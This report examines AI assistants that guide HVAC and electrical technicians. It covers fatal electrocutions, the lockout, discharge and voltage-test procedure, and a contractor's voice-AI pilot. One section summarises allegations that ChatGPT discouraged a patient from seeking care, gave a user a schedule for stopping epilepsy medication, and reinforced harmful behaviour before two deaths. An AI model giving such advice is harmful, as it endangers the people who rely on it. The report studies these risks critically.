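# AI assistants for electrical and HVAC maintenance: hazards, assurance and the limits of voice guidance

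## How maintenance work injures people and where AI assistants come in

Electrical and HVAC (heating, ventilation and air conditioning) maintenance is the inspection, fault-finding and repair of wiring, motors, furnaces, air conditioners and refrigeration plant. Technicians often work alone, on roofs and in plant rooms, on equipment that holds hazardous energy, meaning electrical, mechanical, pressure, thermal or other energy that can injure them. Contractors have begun to give these technicians AI assistants that answer questions about the equipment and in some cases talk them through the repair. An assistant's answer can be wrong or leave out a step, and in this trade a missing step can kill within seconds.

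On 25 July 2025 an HVAC technician in Kentucky died when his right hand touched a wire carrying 440 volts while he was fitting a new fan motor to a rooftop unit on a large retail building. He was 43, held a state licence and had more than 20 years in the trade. The University of Kentucky's injury research centre reconstructed the day in *HVAC Technician Fatally Electrocuted at Commercial Job Site* (KIPRC, 2026). He had finished several house calls that morning, reached the building at 2:05 p.m. and gone up to the roof alone. At 4:30 a maintenance worker who had come to look at a different unit found him face down in front of the equipment. The worker checked the circuit breaker before touching him and found that it was on.

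The investigators named four contributing factors: he was working on an energised system, there was no job hazard analysis (a review beforehand of what could go wrong at each step), he wore no protective equipment, and he was alone. His employer, a firm of six, had given training in lockout, but he did not follow the procedure on that roof. Lockout means fixing the supply switch in the off position with a lock that only the worker it protects should remove.

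Nobody saw the accident either, and the investigators did not explain why the breaker was on. He may have forgotten it, switched off the breaker for a different unit, or turned the power back on to try something. Each possibility would have called for different help. A reminder might have helped if he forgot, but only a measurement at the wires would have shown that he had switched off the wrong breaker.

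Two months earlier, on 19 May, a 23-year-old trainee had died in a Kentucky office building under renovation. KIPRC's *Electrician Trainee Fatally Electrocuted at Commercial Job Site* (2026) reports that he was on a ladder connecting new cable to new ceiling lights, none of which had power yet. By mistake he opened a lighting whip, a short cable that feeds a fixture, belonging to the old lights. It was live at 277 volts. His employer said he took off the caps covering the wire ends, did not test for voltage, and touched the wires. He then fell about 3 feet to a concrete floor. His supervisor was around the corner in the same L-shaped room.

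A colleague later found the trainee's phone on top of the light fixture with an unsent text message on it, and the company believes he was texting while he worked. The investigators listed distraction among the contributing factors and recommended phone-free job sites. They also counted sound from a phone as a distraction, so a contractor who follows their advice will have to reconcile it with any use of a phone-based voice assistant.

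Both employers had taught lockout. The trainee may not have known that the old whip was live, but neither death seems to have happened simply because someone lacked a fact he could have looked up.

### How each hazard injures

An electric shock occurs when current passes through the body. If the current enters through one hand and leaves through the other hand or the feet, it crosses the chest, where about a tenth of an ampere can cause fibrillation, a quivering of the heart that pumps no blood. That current is too small to trip an ordinary 15-ampere breaker. Even smaller currents can make the hand muscles clamp around the conductor so that the person cannot let go.

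Arc flash can burn people standing nearby even if they touch nothing. When a slipped screwdriver or a failed part bridges two conductors, current can jump through the air, and the arc throws out intense heat, molten metal and a pressure wave.

Machines that start unexpectedly are another hazard. A stopped fan may start whenever a thermostat or the building's control system calls for cooling, even if a technician's fingers are between the blades. In 2024 the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 44 deaths, across all occupations, in which running powered equipment struck a worker during maintenance, cleaning or testing.

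Shutting off and locking out the electrical supply protects technicians from mains shock, arc flash and unexpected start-up, provided they isolate the right one. But energy stored in the equipment remains. A capacitor, which helps a motor start and run or smooths the supply inside a variable-speed drive, can hold several hundred volts with the breaker off, and in a drive the charge may take minutes to drain. A technician who has locked out the right breaker can therefore still get a shock, so the full procedure also includes discharging the equipment and then testing that it is dead.

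Refrigerant stays under pressure, at several hundred pounds per square inch on the hot side of many air conditioners. If a technician cuts or heats a line that still holds refrigerant, liquid can burst out and freeze skin or eyes. In a closed plant room the escaping gas can displace the air, and some newer refrigerants can also burn.

Gas furnaces and boilers can leak fuel, which can explode, and a cracked heat exchanger or blocked flue can send carbon monoxide into the building. Carbon monoxide has no smell and stops the blood from carrying oxygen. A bad repair may therefore poison the occupants days after the technician has left. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded 30 deaths in 2024 from explosions of pressure vessels, piping or tyres and 45 from inhaling harmful substances, but these categories are too broad to tell how many involved a refrigerant line or a furnace.

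A shock too weak to stop the heart can still knock someone off a ladder or a roof. In 2024, 27 workers died in falls to a lower level that resulted from some exposure or contact, but the published table does not separate electricity from the other exposures.

### Deaths, and how many of them guidance could touch

The Electrical Safety Foundation International (ESFI), a US non-profit, compiles electrical deaths from two government sources with different totals. The larger total comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose census of fatal work injuries draws on death certificates, police reports, news reports and other records. Using that census, ESFI's *Workplace Injury & Fatality Statistics* (2026) reports that 2,070 of the 70,276 workers who died at work between 2011 and 2024 were killed by contact with electricity. That is 2.9%, though the same page also gives a share of 5.6%, which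 does not match its own totals. The Bureau's *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026) lists 130 electrical deaths in 2024, the latest year, down from 142 in 2023.

HVAC mechanics died from electricity at an average rate of 0.98 per 100,000 workers, about nine times the rate of 0.11 for all occupations. The rate for electricians was 2.89. But most HVAC mechanics who die at work die of other causes. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Rate and number of fatal work injuries in selected occupations* puts their deaths from all causes at 33 in 2024, or 6.7 per 100,000 full-time workers, which is twice the rate for all workers and higher than the electricians' 5.3. Electricity would then account for roughly one HVAC death in seven, though this estimate compares a fourteen-year average with a single year.

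The smaller total, 1,654 deaths over the same fourteen years, appears in ESFI's *Workplace Safety Trends* and comes from the investigation reports of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator. OSHA's authority covers employers and their staff, but a fifth of the electrical deaths in the larger count were of self-employed people. OSHA also publishes a report only once it is complete. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics warns against comparing its counts with other agencies' without allowing for such differences. However, the OSHA reports describe how each accident happened, so the deaths can be sorted by cause. The last column of the table below is a judgement about ordinary repair instructions and has no official standing.

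| Cause of death in OSHA reports, 2011–2024 | Share | Could repair guidance bear on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with an overhead power line | 49% (809 deaths) | Hardly ever |
| Unexpected contact with the equipment the person was working on | 20% (325) | Yes |
| Contact with live equipment nearby | 12% (204) | Yes, if the guidance extends to the surroundings |
| Work on parts known to be live | 4% | Yes |
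| Ground fault, including faulty cords and tools | 4% | Sometimes |
| Damaged wiring or equipment | 3% | Sometimes |
| Arc flash | 2% (26) | Yes |

The foundation's poster gives 42.8% for overhead lines, but 809 out of 1,654 is 49%. Either way, it is the largest group by a wide margin, and it has little to do with repair. Workers don't consult a fan-motor procedure before lifting a ladder near a power line, so even a flawless assistant would not prevent these deaths.

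The technician's death in Kentucky would probably fall under unexpected contact, and the trainee's under nearby equipment. Those two categories and work on known live parts account for about 600 deaths across all trades nationwide in fourteen years, or about 43 a year. A few more are in ESFI's "Other" category, which includes troubleshooting and failures of the lockout procedure. These are the deaths that guidance might reduce or increase, depending on its quality. Nonfatal injuries are much more common. In 2023 and 2024 combined, 5,180 electrical injuries caused workers to miss days of work.

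### What an assistant is and does

These assistants run on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what text is likely to come next. It builds an answer piece by piece from these predictions, and nothing in that process checks whether the answer is true. TVOvermind's *The First Documented Case Of ChatGPT Poisoning* quotes OpenAI's researchers comparing the models to students who sometimes guess at hard exam questions when they are unsure. A technician who asks about a fan motor will tend to get the answer that suits most units of that kind, which will often be correct. For an older model, like the discontinued one on the Kentucky roof, the manual may specify something different, and the wrong answer can be worded just as confidently as the right one.

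Developers use grounding to restrict a model's answers to supplied documents, such as the manufacturer's manual. The software usually searches those documents for passages that resemble the question, then gives them to the model with the question and an instruction to answer only from them. This makes the model less likely to invent a procedure, but it does not ensure that the search found the page for this unit, that the manual covers the fault, or that the technician described the fault correctly. An answer can also omit a safety step that appears elsewhere in the manual. If one chapter requires the technician to cut the power and another explains how to replace the motor, an answer drawn only from the motor replacement page may not mention cutting the power.

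With a voice assistant, software turns the technician's speech into text, a language model produces an answer from that text (with or without grounding), and a synthetic voice reads the answer out. This appeals to a technician who has both hands inside a cabinet. But an error at any step passes to the next, and it can be as small as mishearing "the breaker's now off" as "the breaker's not off" beside a running compressor. A spoken answer is also gone once the voice finishes, whereas a printed page can be reread.

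A voice-only assistant receives information from the worksite only through its microphone. If a technician says the wires are dead, the assistant has no voltage reading to confirm it, and cannot tell whether the technician tested them properly or only glanced at the wrong breaker.

How much this matters depends on what the contractor uses the software for. Some assistants only retrieve documents. The technician asks for the wiring diagram of a particular unit, gets the manufacturer's page, and judges how to apply it. The main danger is getting a page for the wrong model. Other assistants recommend the next step, and so take over part of the technician's judgement, including which steps to omit. Many products will do both, and even summarising a manual page involves choosing what to leave out. Systems that control equipment directly, by starting a fan or closing a valve, raise questions of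 machine safety that lie outside this subject.

An assistant that recommends steps also raises the question of who may follow them. CDC's *Electrical Safety in the Workplace* advises employers to assign electrical work only to qualified persons, meaning people with the training and demonstrated skill to recognise and avoid the task's electrical hazards. A qualified person can notice when a recommended step is odd. The Kentucky trainee had eleven months' experience, and someone in his position might well not notice, yet step-by-step instructions look most useful for workers like him.

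### Injuries from AI advice

A limited search of news reports and incident databases found no electrical injury publicly attributed to AI advice. In the nearest case, the chatbot of the Australian hardware chain Bunnings gave a customer six steps for replacing the plug on an extension cord. Inside Retail's *Bunnings addresses ‘illegal advice’ from its AI chatbot* (2025) reported the advice because state law reserves that work for qualified professionals.

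Online instructions have, however, been blamed for electrocutions before, without any AI involved. *DIY electrical projects can kill you*, from Ontario's Electrical Safety Authority, blames online videos and articles for encouraging dangerous home projects, including burning branching patterns into wood with a home-built high-voltage generator. This practice has killed five people in Ontario in recent years and at least 30 worldwide. Presumably, investigators could connect these deaths to online instructions partly because the apparatus is so unusual. But when a technician dies replacing a fan motor, the unfinished job looks the same whatever he had read or heard beforehand.

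The cases in which people blame a chatbot for bodily harm are mostly medical. The AI Incident Database lists one as *ChatGPT-4o Allegedly Discouraged Florida Pastor From Seeking Care Before Pulmonary Embolism*. Another concerns Bowen Wan, a Seattle software engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026. Rediff News' *ChatGPT advice kills Seattle woman* reports that her death was thought to be a complication of the illness until her parents found her conversations with ChatGPT. The family's lawsuit, quoted in Comic Sands' *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Tells Her To Stop Taking Epilepsy Medication*, alleges that the chatbot gave her a schedule for coming off her medication. These are one side's claims, and the headlines go further than the claims do. But if her parents had not found the conversations, the records would still attribute her death to epilepsy alone.

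Workplace investigators have even less reason to look for an AI assistant's role. On the Kentucky roof, they used data from the technician's truck to establish when he arrived, but their report does not mention a phone or what he had consulted. In the trainee's case, the phone was discovered only because a colleague went back for his belongings. The OSHA figures list causes by physical contact and have no category for advice. A lone worker who dies cannot report what the assistant recommended, and one who gets a mild shock may never report it. AI incident collections do not fill the gap because they rely on press coverage. *AI Chatbot ChatGPT Implicated in Two Tragic Deaths Through Harmful Reinforcement* (2025), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, bases its classification on a news article. An accident would not appear in these collections if no newspaper covered it or if the coverage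 did not mention the software.

A contractor also cannot learn much from deaths among its own technicians. At the average rate for HVAC mechanics, a firm with 100 technicians would expect one fatal electrocution in about a thousand years, so it could not tell from its record whether an assistant had doubled or halved the danger.

Because accident records provide so little information, people disagree about what should protect the technician. Supporters of voice guidance think an assistant that speaks the right step at the right moment, including safety steps, will work better than memory and a manual left in the truck. Supporters of draft and approve would let AI prepare the procedure or recommendation but require a named person to accept it before anyone acts. Advocates of physical controls think a tired person can skip a spoken check like any other instruction, so they want devices, such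 as interlocks, that prevent or detect danger without relying on anyone's memory or judgement at that moment.

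## Lockout, discharge and the test for absence of voltage

People who disagree about voice guidance, human approval and physical controls mostly accept the same procedure for making equipment dead. It has more steps than switching off and checking because several steps can fail without any visible sign, and later steps are needed to detect those failures.

Replacing the condenser fan motor of a rooftop unit shows how this works. The fan blows outdoor air across a coil to carry away the building's heat. Suppose the unit runs on a 480-volt three-phase supply, which has three live conductors, and a disconnect switch is beside it on the roof.

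### The rules that apply

Replacing a fan motor involves handling both blades and wires, so the employer has to satisfy two federal rules. OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, usually called 1910.147, covers servicing in which a machine could start unexpectedly or release stored energy. It applies to the fan blades but not to electrical hazards from work on or near conductors. Those hazards fall under 1910.333, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Selection and use of work practices* (2022).

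Under 1910.333, employers must have live parts at 50 volts or more to ground switched off before anyone works on or near them, unless switching off would add danger or the work cannot be done dead. Conductors that are switched off but not locked or tagged still count as live. The rule also requires a qualified person to check that the parts are dead by trying the controls and then testing the parts with an instrument. 1910.147 requires the worker to verify isolation but does not specify a method.

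Readers can easily find one of these rules and miss the other. The Texas Department of Insurance's *HVAC Technician Safety Fact Sheet* (2026) rightly advises technicians to lock out, test circuits and never assume that the power is off. It lists thirteen OSHA standards or groups of standards that may apply to their work, including those on asbestos and drinking water, but omits 1910.333. It also does not mention capacitors, so an assistant that relies on it could repeat its advice accurately and still leave out the discharge step.

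The rules also differ on the order of steps. Under 1910.147, stored energy is released after the locks go on. 1910.333 lists discharging capacitors before applying locks, and it requires employers to follow its steps in the order given. A technician who followed that order literally would discharge a capacitor while someone else could still switch the supply back on. Under a note in the Code of Federal Regulations, however, OSHA will accept a procedure built on 1910.147 if it also covers the electrical hazards, includes the instrument test and adds a second safeguard wherever a tag replaces a lock. Locking first is safer, and the job described here follows that order. But software that assembles a procedure from passages of both rules could produce either order and cite a regulation for it.

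The third document is NFPA 70E, the workplace electrical safety standard of the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a US standards body. It gives more technical detail than OSHA's rules but isn't a federal regulation. According to Brainfiller's *2027 NFPA 70E*, the 2024 edition has eight steps for making equipment electrically safe, and the seventh is the absence-of-voltage test.

The 2027 edition of NFPA 70E now appears to be out. Phillips (2026), who sits on the standard's technical committee, wrote in May in *2027 NFPA 70E Update* that it was still unpublished. By 11 June NFPA (2026) was describing the edition's requirements in the present tense, and Rice treated it as published in *NFPA 70E 2027*, a safety vendor's post of 12 August. Contractors' written procedures will probably keep citing the 2024 edition for some time.

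### Replacing the motor, step by step

The technician starts by identifying every source of energy in the unit. Besides the obvious 480-volt supply, there may be a separate 120-volt circuit for a service outlet, a gas line to a heating section, and control wires carrying voltage from the building's management system. Wind can also turn the fan with all the power off. This step guards against a second supply that stays live after the main switch opens, which a general procedure will not reveal. Yet for electrical work, OSHA accepts a written procedure so general that it would be the same for every rooftop unit. ISHN's *OSHA letter of interpretation 1910.333 for lockout/tagout procedure* (2020) reports that an employer may use a copy of the lockout part of 1910.333.

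Next the technician notifies the people affected by the shutdown. OSHA requires notice before the locks go on and again after they come off, and an outside contractor and the building's own employer must tell each other about their lockout procedures. Someone who hasn't been told about the shutdown may notice the building getting warm and try to reset the breaker.

The technician then shuts the unit down at its controls and lets the fan stop. This avoids opening the main switch under load, which can draw an arc. But a thermostat or push button usually only opens a contactor, an electrically operated switch inside the unit. Some contactors interrupt only some of the conductors, so a stopped motor can still have a live wire attached. For this reason, 1910.333 prohibits employers from relying on control devices alone or substituting an interlock for lockout.

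To isolate a unit, a technician opens its disconnect switch, which keeps the thermostat from restarting the fan if the switch is the right one and works. On a roof with several identical units, a label may have faded or been wrong from the start. One of the switch's three poles can also weld shut while the handle still moves to "off". Marchese (2010), in *Ice Breaker*, warned HVAC technicians about such internal defects and about bypassed switches. Even when a working switch is open, its incoming terminals remain live.

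With the switch open, the technician fits a personal lock and a tag so that nobody else can restore the power by mistake. A tag alone is weaker than a lock, and OSHA cautions that tags may create a false sense of security. 1910.333 allows a lock without a tag only for a single circuit, within one shift, when the exposed workers know the procedure. The lock keeps the switch open, but the technician may have locked the wrong switch.

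The technician next controls stored energy by securing the fan blades against the wind and discharging the motor's capacitor by a method that suits its size. The refrigerant can stay in place because this job does not open the pipes. If stored energy could build up again, 1910.147 requires the technician to keep verifying isolation until the job ends or the energy can no longer build up.

A qualified person then tries the controls. Setting the thermostat to call for cooling should produce no response. If the unit starts, the technician has locked out the wrong one. The check is weaker on this job because the fan motor has failed and the fan will stay still whether the power is on or off. The technician would have to listen for the contactor or the compressor, and those could also be silent for some other reason.

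### The test for absence of voltage

The technician has to treat the conductors as live, and wear the protective equipment for live work, until a measurement shows that they are dead. The 2024 edition of NFPA 70E added a requirement to test at the point of work, according to e-Hazard's *What Changes Were Adopted by NFPA 70E in 2024?*. On a rooftop unit, the technician needs to test on the supply side of the contactor as well as at the motor. If the contactor is open, the motor's wires will read zero even with the disconnect switch closed, and a call for cooling a minute later would make them live.

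One reason to choose the test points carefully is that refrigerant pressure can blow a weakened terminal out of a compressor, as Marchese explains. ACHR News' *Tech Page* (2002) advises against taking electrical measurements at compressor terminals while the system is under pressure.

NFPA 70E requires tests both from conductor to conductor and from each conductor to ground, as Fluke's *Electrical testing safety* notes. Three conductors therefore need six readings. Someone in a hurry might see the second set as duplication, but each set can miss a fault that the other finds. These are the readings to expect on a 480-volt supply whose neutral point is grounded:

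| Condition | Between conductors | Conductor to ground |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong switch opened, everything still live | 480 V | 277 V |
| One switch pole stuck closed | Can be near zero | 277 V |
| Everything live, but the tester's ground lead touches painted metal | 480 V | Near zero |
| Capacitor still charged across two conductors | Up to several hundred volts DC | Can be near zero |
| Tester not working | Zero | Zero |
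| Circuit dead | Zero | Zero |

The stuck pole is the least intuitive of these. Suppose one conductor is still live and a transformer winding inside the unit connects it to a second conductor that the switch did disconnect. Both conductors are then at 277 volts to ground. A tester connected between them reads almost zero because it measures only the voltage difference, but anyone who touches either conductor while standing on a grounded metal frame can get a shock from the full 277 volts.

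The test can also reveal the danger of backfeed, which is voltage arriving from the load side, for example from a generator, or from a transformer that another supply is energising in reverse. A control transformer that normally steps 480 volts down to 24 can step 24 volts from an outside source back up to 480. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the test to cover both backfeed and voltage induced by nearby conductors. A technician who has opened and locked the correct switch still needs this check, because neither problem comes through that switch.

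A dead tester can make a live circuit look dead, so the technician proves the tester on a known live source, takes the six readings, and proves it again. The second proof catches a fuse, lead or battery that failed during the test. The federal rule, 1910.333, requires this check before and after only on circuits above 600 volts, which leaves out the 480-volt rooftop unit and nearly everything else an HVAC technician opens. NFPA 70E requires it at lower voltages too, and guidance from Great Britain's Health and Safety Executive advises proving a voltage detector immediately before and after use, even on ordinary mains equipment. An assistant relying only on the federal rule could correctly tell an American technician that the law does not require this step, but a British technician asking about a 400-volt unit should get a different answer.

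A technician can prove a tester and still have it on the wrong setting. A meter set to AC can show little or nothing across a capacitor charged with DC, so the technician needs a DC reading there and should prove the DC range too. A proximity tester, the pen-shaped kind that glows near a live wire, is useful only as a first check, and Fluke recommends following it with a meter that touches the conductor. In its first draft of the 2027 edition, the NFPA committee explained that such instruments need a minimum voltage to operate and so are "not suitable to test for the absence of voltage" (NFPA, 2024).

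The 2027 edition also covers circuits where a reading of zero volts may not be enough to show that work is safe. Phillips cites airfield lighting and the secondary side of a current transformer (a device for measuring large currents), both of which can carry a hazardous current at very low voltage. The standard now requires additional tests for such circuits, such as a test for absence of current. Fan motor circuits will seldom need these tests.

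### Restoring the power

With the new motor in place, the technician checks that no tools, jumper wires or grounding leads remain in the unit, refits the covers, and warns anyone nearby. The person who fitted the lock then removes it, checks that everyone is clear, and closes the switch. If that person has left the site, OSHA lets the employer have the lock removed only under a special procedure. The employer must verify that the lock's owner has gone, make reasonable efforts to contact them, and make sure they know the lock has been removed before they resume work there.

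The inspection matters because a forgotten shorting lead causes a short circuit as soon as the switch closes. The task tables in NFPA 70E, which UConn (2025) reproduces, include operating a switch for the first time after maintenance. Closing the switch is therefore one of the hazardous moments of the job, even though the repair may feel finished.

### How long a capacitor stays dangerous

A single-phase fan motor often has a run capacitor. The energy in a capacitor is

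E = ½CV²

where E is in joules, C is the capacitance in farads and V is the voltage. Phillips (2020), in *Beware the Hazards That Lurketh*, specifies that V is the peak voltage. A capacitor rated at 370 volts AC can see peaks of about 523 volts, since the AC figure is a kind of average and the peak is √2 times higher. The power may go off at any point in the cycle, so the technician has to assume the peak. For a 45-microfarad capacitor that gives about 6.2 joules.

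NFPA 70E sets thresholds above which stored energy requires controls. SLAC's *Hazardous Energy Thresholds* (2025) lists those in the 2024 edition: 100 joules below 100 volts, 1 joule from 100 volts up to 400 volts, and 0.25 joules at 400 volts and above. NFPA's committee draft rearranged the chapter containing them and described the change as editorial, so the thresholds are probably the same in the 2027 edition, though the capacitor article's number may have changed.

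The run capacitor holds about 25 times the threshold for its voltage. Berkeley Lab's *Working Safely with Hazardous Capacitors* (2021) associates 0.25 joules at 400 volts with reflex injuries and 10 joules at 100 volts with fibrillation. By those figures, the capacitor is unlikely to stop a heart, but it could easily make someone near the edge of a roof jerk backwards. According to a draft electrical safety handbook from DOE, the US Department of Energy, skin breaks down at about 400 to 500 volts and then lets much more current through, which may explain why the limit is stricter from 400 volts.

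The usual trade advice is to discharge a capacitor through a 20,000-ohm, 5-watt resistor. ACHR News printed it in 2002 and Marchese repeated it in 2010, adding that the technician should hold the resistor with insulated pliers. The voltage falls according to

V(t) = V₀e^(−t/RC)

where V₀ is the starting voltage, t is the time in seconds and R is the resistance in ohms. The product RC sets the pace. For the run capacitor it is 0.9 seconds, and the voltage drops to 50 in about 2.1 seconds.

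Now apply the same rule to a variable-speed drive, which some rooftop units use to control a fan or compressor. Its capacitors sit on an internal DC connection called the bus. With 2,000 microfarads at 650 volts, the results are very different:

| | Run capacitor, 45 µF | Drive bus, 2,000 µF |
|---|---|---|
| Starting voltage | 523 V | 650 V |
| Stored energy | 6.2 J | 422 J |
| Time to fall to 50 V through 20,000 ohms | 2.1 s | 103 s |
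| Voltage left after 5 seconds | 2 V | 574 V |
| Heat in the resistor at first | 14 W | 21 W |
| Time above the resistor's 5-watt rating | Under 0.5 s | 29 s |

Someone who has discharged hundreds of run capacitors might hold the resistor in place for five seconds, which is more than enough for those but would leave 574 volts on the drive. The resistor may also fail, because a run capacitor initially overloads it for less than half a second, while the drive does so for about 29 seconds. If the resistor burns open during that time, it stops conducting and leaves the bus charged, perhaps with no visible damage.

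Neither article limits its rule to small capacitors. The magazine now also invites readers of the 2002 page to put questions to its AI search tool. If an assistant retrieved this rule for a question about a drive, it would be repeating published advice from a respected trade source, and a technician who followed it could get a severe shock. Sandia National Laboratories tells its staff to calculate the energy when in doubt, but a technician on a roof may not know the drive's capacitance and then has to rely on the manufacturer's waiting time.

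That time can be long because faster discharge wastes more power. Drives commonly have a bleed resistor, which sits permanently across the capacitors and drains them when the power goes off, but also gives off heat whenever the drive is running. To bring this bus down to 50 volts in one minute, the resistor would have to give off about 36 watts continuously, whereas allowing five minutes cuts this to about 7 watts. Phillips reports that the National Electrical Code, the US installation code, requires capacitors up to 1,000 volts to fall to 50 volts within a minute. But that article of the code may not cover capacitors built into other equipment, so one minute is not a safe assumption for a drive.

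The waiting time is valid only if the bleed resistor works, and Marchese warns that one fitted to a start capacitor may be electrically open. A technician therefore needs to wait the time the manufacturer specifies and then measure the DC voltage at the terminals the manufacturer names. If voltage remains, the next step is the manufacturer's discharge procedure. Placing a screwdriver across the terminals instead can release 422 joules almost at once, well above the 100 joules at which Berkeley Lab warns of skin burns and hearing damage.

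The NFPA draft's new article on double-layer capacitors, which have very high capacitance, requires a written method that includes the test for voltage, the expected discharge time, and what to do if energy is still present. An AI answer about a drive should include the same three things, and the discharge time has to come from that drive's documents.

Motor windings can mislead people in a similar way. In a healthy single-phase motor, the run capacitor quickly discharges through the windings when the power goes off, so technicians may come to expect capacitors to be empty. In the failed motor this technician has come to repair, a winding may have burned open or a wire may have come loose, which removes that path and can leave the capacitor charged. Many units also combine the fan and compressor capacitors in a single can with three terminals, and discharging one pair of terminals can leave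 the other section charged.

### When diagnosis needs live power

Before replacing the motor, the technician has to establish that it is at fault. The technician can do some tests with the unit locked out, such as measuring the resistance of the windings or testing the capacitor after discharging it. ACHR News warns never to use an ohmmeter on an energised circuit. But the unit needs power for the technician to check whether the control signal reaches the contactor, whether 480 volts reaches the motor, and how much current the motor draws. The Code of Federal Regulations allows a circuit to stay live for tests that are possible only when it is energised.

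During work on live parts, the lock no longer protects the technician, and safety depends on skill, distance and equipment. Only a qualified person may do this work. Section 1910.333 requires insulated tools, suitable protective equipment and enough light to see the parts, and it prohibits metal jewellery that might touch them. It also forbids reaching blindly into places that may contain live parts. Only a qualified person may defeat an interlock, such as a door switch that cuts the power, and they must restore it afterwards.

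Low-voltage checks can still be dangerous when higher-voltage parts are exposed nearby. NFPA's draft tables list work on control circuits at 125 volts or below as unlikely to cause an arc flash, as long as nothing above 125 volts is exposed nearby. A 24-volt thermostat circuit in a rooftop unit may not meet that condition, because it often shares a cabinet with the 480-volt contactor. An assistant that judged the danger from the technician's question about a 24-volt wire would miss the much larger hazard from the contactor.

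The standard also separates measuring from repairing. e-Hazard's *OSHA Letter of Interpretation Seeks to Clarify “Continuous Industrial Process”* says that live work is almost never authorised, but explicitly excludes voltage testing and troubleshooting from that judgement. NFPA 70E has also exempted them from its permit for energised work when a qualified person does them with proper protection. Tightening a loose terminal found during testing would be repair, so the technician should lock out first. This is difficult for step-by-step guidance to handle, because the test and the repair may be seconds apart and involve the same screw.

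The exemption also affects whether a second person must be present. Phillips (2026) reports in *Changes to Article 130* that the 2027 edition requires an additional person with emergency response training when live work needs a permit that specifies shock or arc flash protection. NFPA's short notice describes the rule more broadly, as covering justified energised work that puts the worker at risk. If the exemption for testing carries over, a technician could take voltage readings alone on a roof and still comply with the standard, with nobody there to cut the power or call for help.

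In many repairs, the technician fits a part, restores power to see whether it helped, and opens the unit again. OSHA's sequence for this is to clear the tools, move people away, remove the lock, energise and test, then switch off and repeat the whole lockout procedure. The second lockout is easy to shorten, because the technician did it all ten minutes earlier and knows which switch to use. An assistant may also still have "locked out and tested" in its record of the conversation. But the capacitor has charged again during the test run, and a switch pole that opened properly the first time may not have opened the second time.

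## The case for guiding technicians by voice

Technicians often carry out lockout, discharge and the voltage test from memory. Supporters of voice guidance see this reliance on memory as the weak point in the procedure, and they expect it to become a bigger problem as the technicians who know the steps best retire.

CBS News' *Trades in the Bay Area implementing AI to optimize service calls* (2026) reports that retirements account for around 40% of the 2.1 million job openings a year in the US skilled trades, or roughly 840,000. David Gharamany, a technician with almost 20 years' experience at the HVAC contractor Art of Comfort, records what he finds on each call so that the firm's AI can offer it to the next technician who finds a similar fault. He says technicians will be able to use the AI instead of calling him.

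Manuals should make up for lost experience, but technicians often don't consult them. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (Ha, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on aircraft maintenance, where technicians must follow the manual. Studies it cites found that technicians spend 20 to 40% of their time looking for information, and that work on a single Airbus A320 connector required 62 manual sections and 11 other documents. Keyword search is of limited help because manufacturers use different names for the same part, such as "washer" and "spacer". Ha and colleagues built a system that searches a 961-page Cessna manual and drafts an answer in about 17 seconds. They tested it on 400 questions that a language model wrote and specialists checked, so its effect on technicians at work is unknown.

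A technician wearing gloves, with both hands in a cabinet, can't turn pages. Pankaj Prasad, whose company Airwave sells a voice assistant called Jarvis, told NS Energy that technicians used to walk back to the truck when they didn't know something, sometimes losing an hour. He also thinks they hold back questions for fear of looking incompetent in front of a supervisor. He said technicians with the right information to hand are "less likely to skip steps or guess wrong", but he gave no data.

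People may well guess wrong about maintenance more often than their employers suppose. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) put 40 questions about the right maintenance action, mostly on heating and cooling equipment, to nine people, who got 45% right. Twelve of the questions received no correct answers, although the specialists behind them had rated all 12 as entry level. How far these results apply to technicians depends on how much the nine people resembled them.

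A voice assistant can supply facts, but it can also bring up a step that the technician didn't think to ask about. This matters because neither Kentucky death seems to have happened simply for lack of a fact. On the fan motor job, the assistant could read out the steps in order, wait for a reply to each, and hold back the motor instructions until the technician had called out all six voltages. After the test run, it could start the lockout sequence again, when a tired technician is likely to feel that once was enough. A printed card listing the same steps can't interrupt the technician, and someone working alone on a roof has no colleague to ask whether the capacitor is discharged.

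But this argument depends on the assistant speaking up without being asked. One that only answers questions would have stayed silent on the Kentucky roof unless the technician had asked it something, and most of what vendors describe is closer to answering questions and talking through a diagnosis.

### The Comfort Systems USA pilot

Comfort Systems USA is a national contractor with more than 3,600 field technicians in over 45 operating companies. *Inside Comfort Systems USA's Bet on Voice AI for Technician Support* (Keating, 2025) is the fullest independent account of its voice AI pilot. It is based on interviews with Denny Lawrence, who leads the contractor's technology and innovation team, and a vice-president of Aquant, which supplies the software.

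Comfort already had a human version of the service, the FIX Center, a hotline on which eight senior technicians help colleagues with faults. In *Comfort Systems USA is Redefining Service with Voice AI*, an undated article for Aquant, McPadden reports that the hotline handled about 13,000 cases and 28,000 calls in 2024, up to an unstated month, and that 36% of the technicians use it. That is around 1,300 people sharing eight experts, who took an average of 3,500 calls each, so it is understandable that the company wanted help.

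The assistant, which Comfort calls Mark, talks to technicians through a headset. Comfort first trained it on manufacturers' manuals and internal HVAC knowledge. Lawrence said this was to avoid third-party sources, which might contain troubleshooting opinions instead of manufacturers' facts. Mark's first answers were "fragmented or incomplete". They improved after Comfort added training documents on basic HVAC concepts, which McPadden said helped the software match technicians' descriptions of faults to those in the manuals. The collection grew from about 20 documents to more than 700 manuals. Lawrence was pleased that Mark rarely had trouble with technicians' vocabulary, but it had no answer to questions that the documents didn't cover.

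When Mark can't answer, the call goes to a live FIX Center agent with the context from the conversation, so the technician doesn't have to start again. This is a sensible safeguard, but it works only if the software detects that it has no good answer. The context may also include the technician's statement that the power is off, and the agent can't see whether that is true.

Comfort has also tested Mark against its human troubleshooters. Lawrence called this "sort of a competition" but gave no score. McPadden reports accuracy of around 60–70% in Comfort's internal tests but does not say what counted as correct. The harm in the other 30–40% of cases depends on how Mark failed. Handing over the call would delay the technician by a few minutes, but a confident wrong answer about discharging a drive could injure someone.

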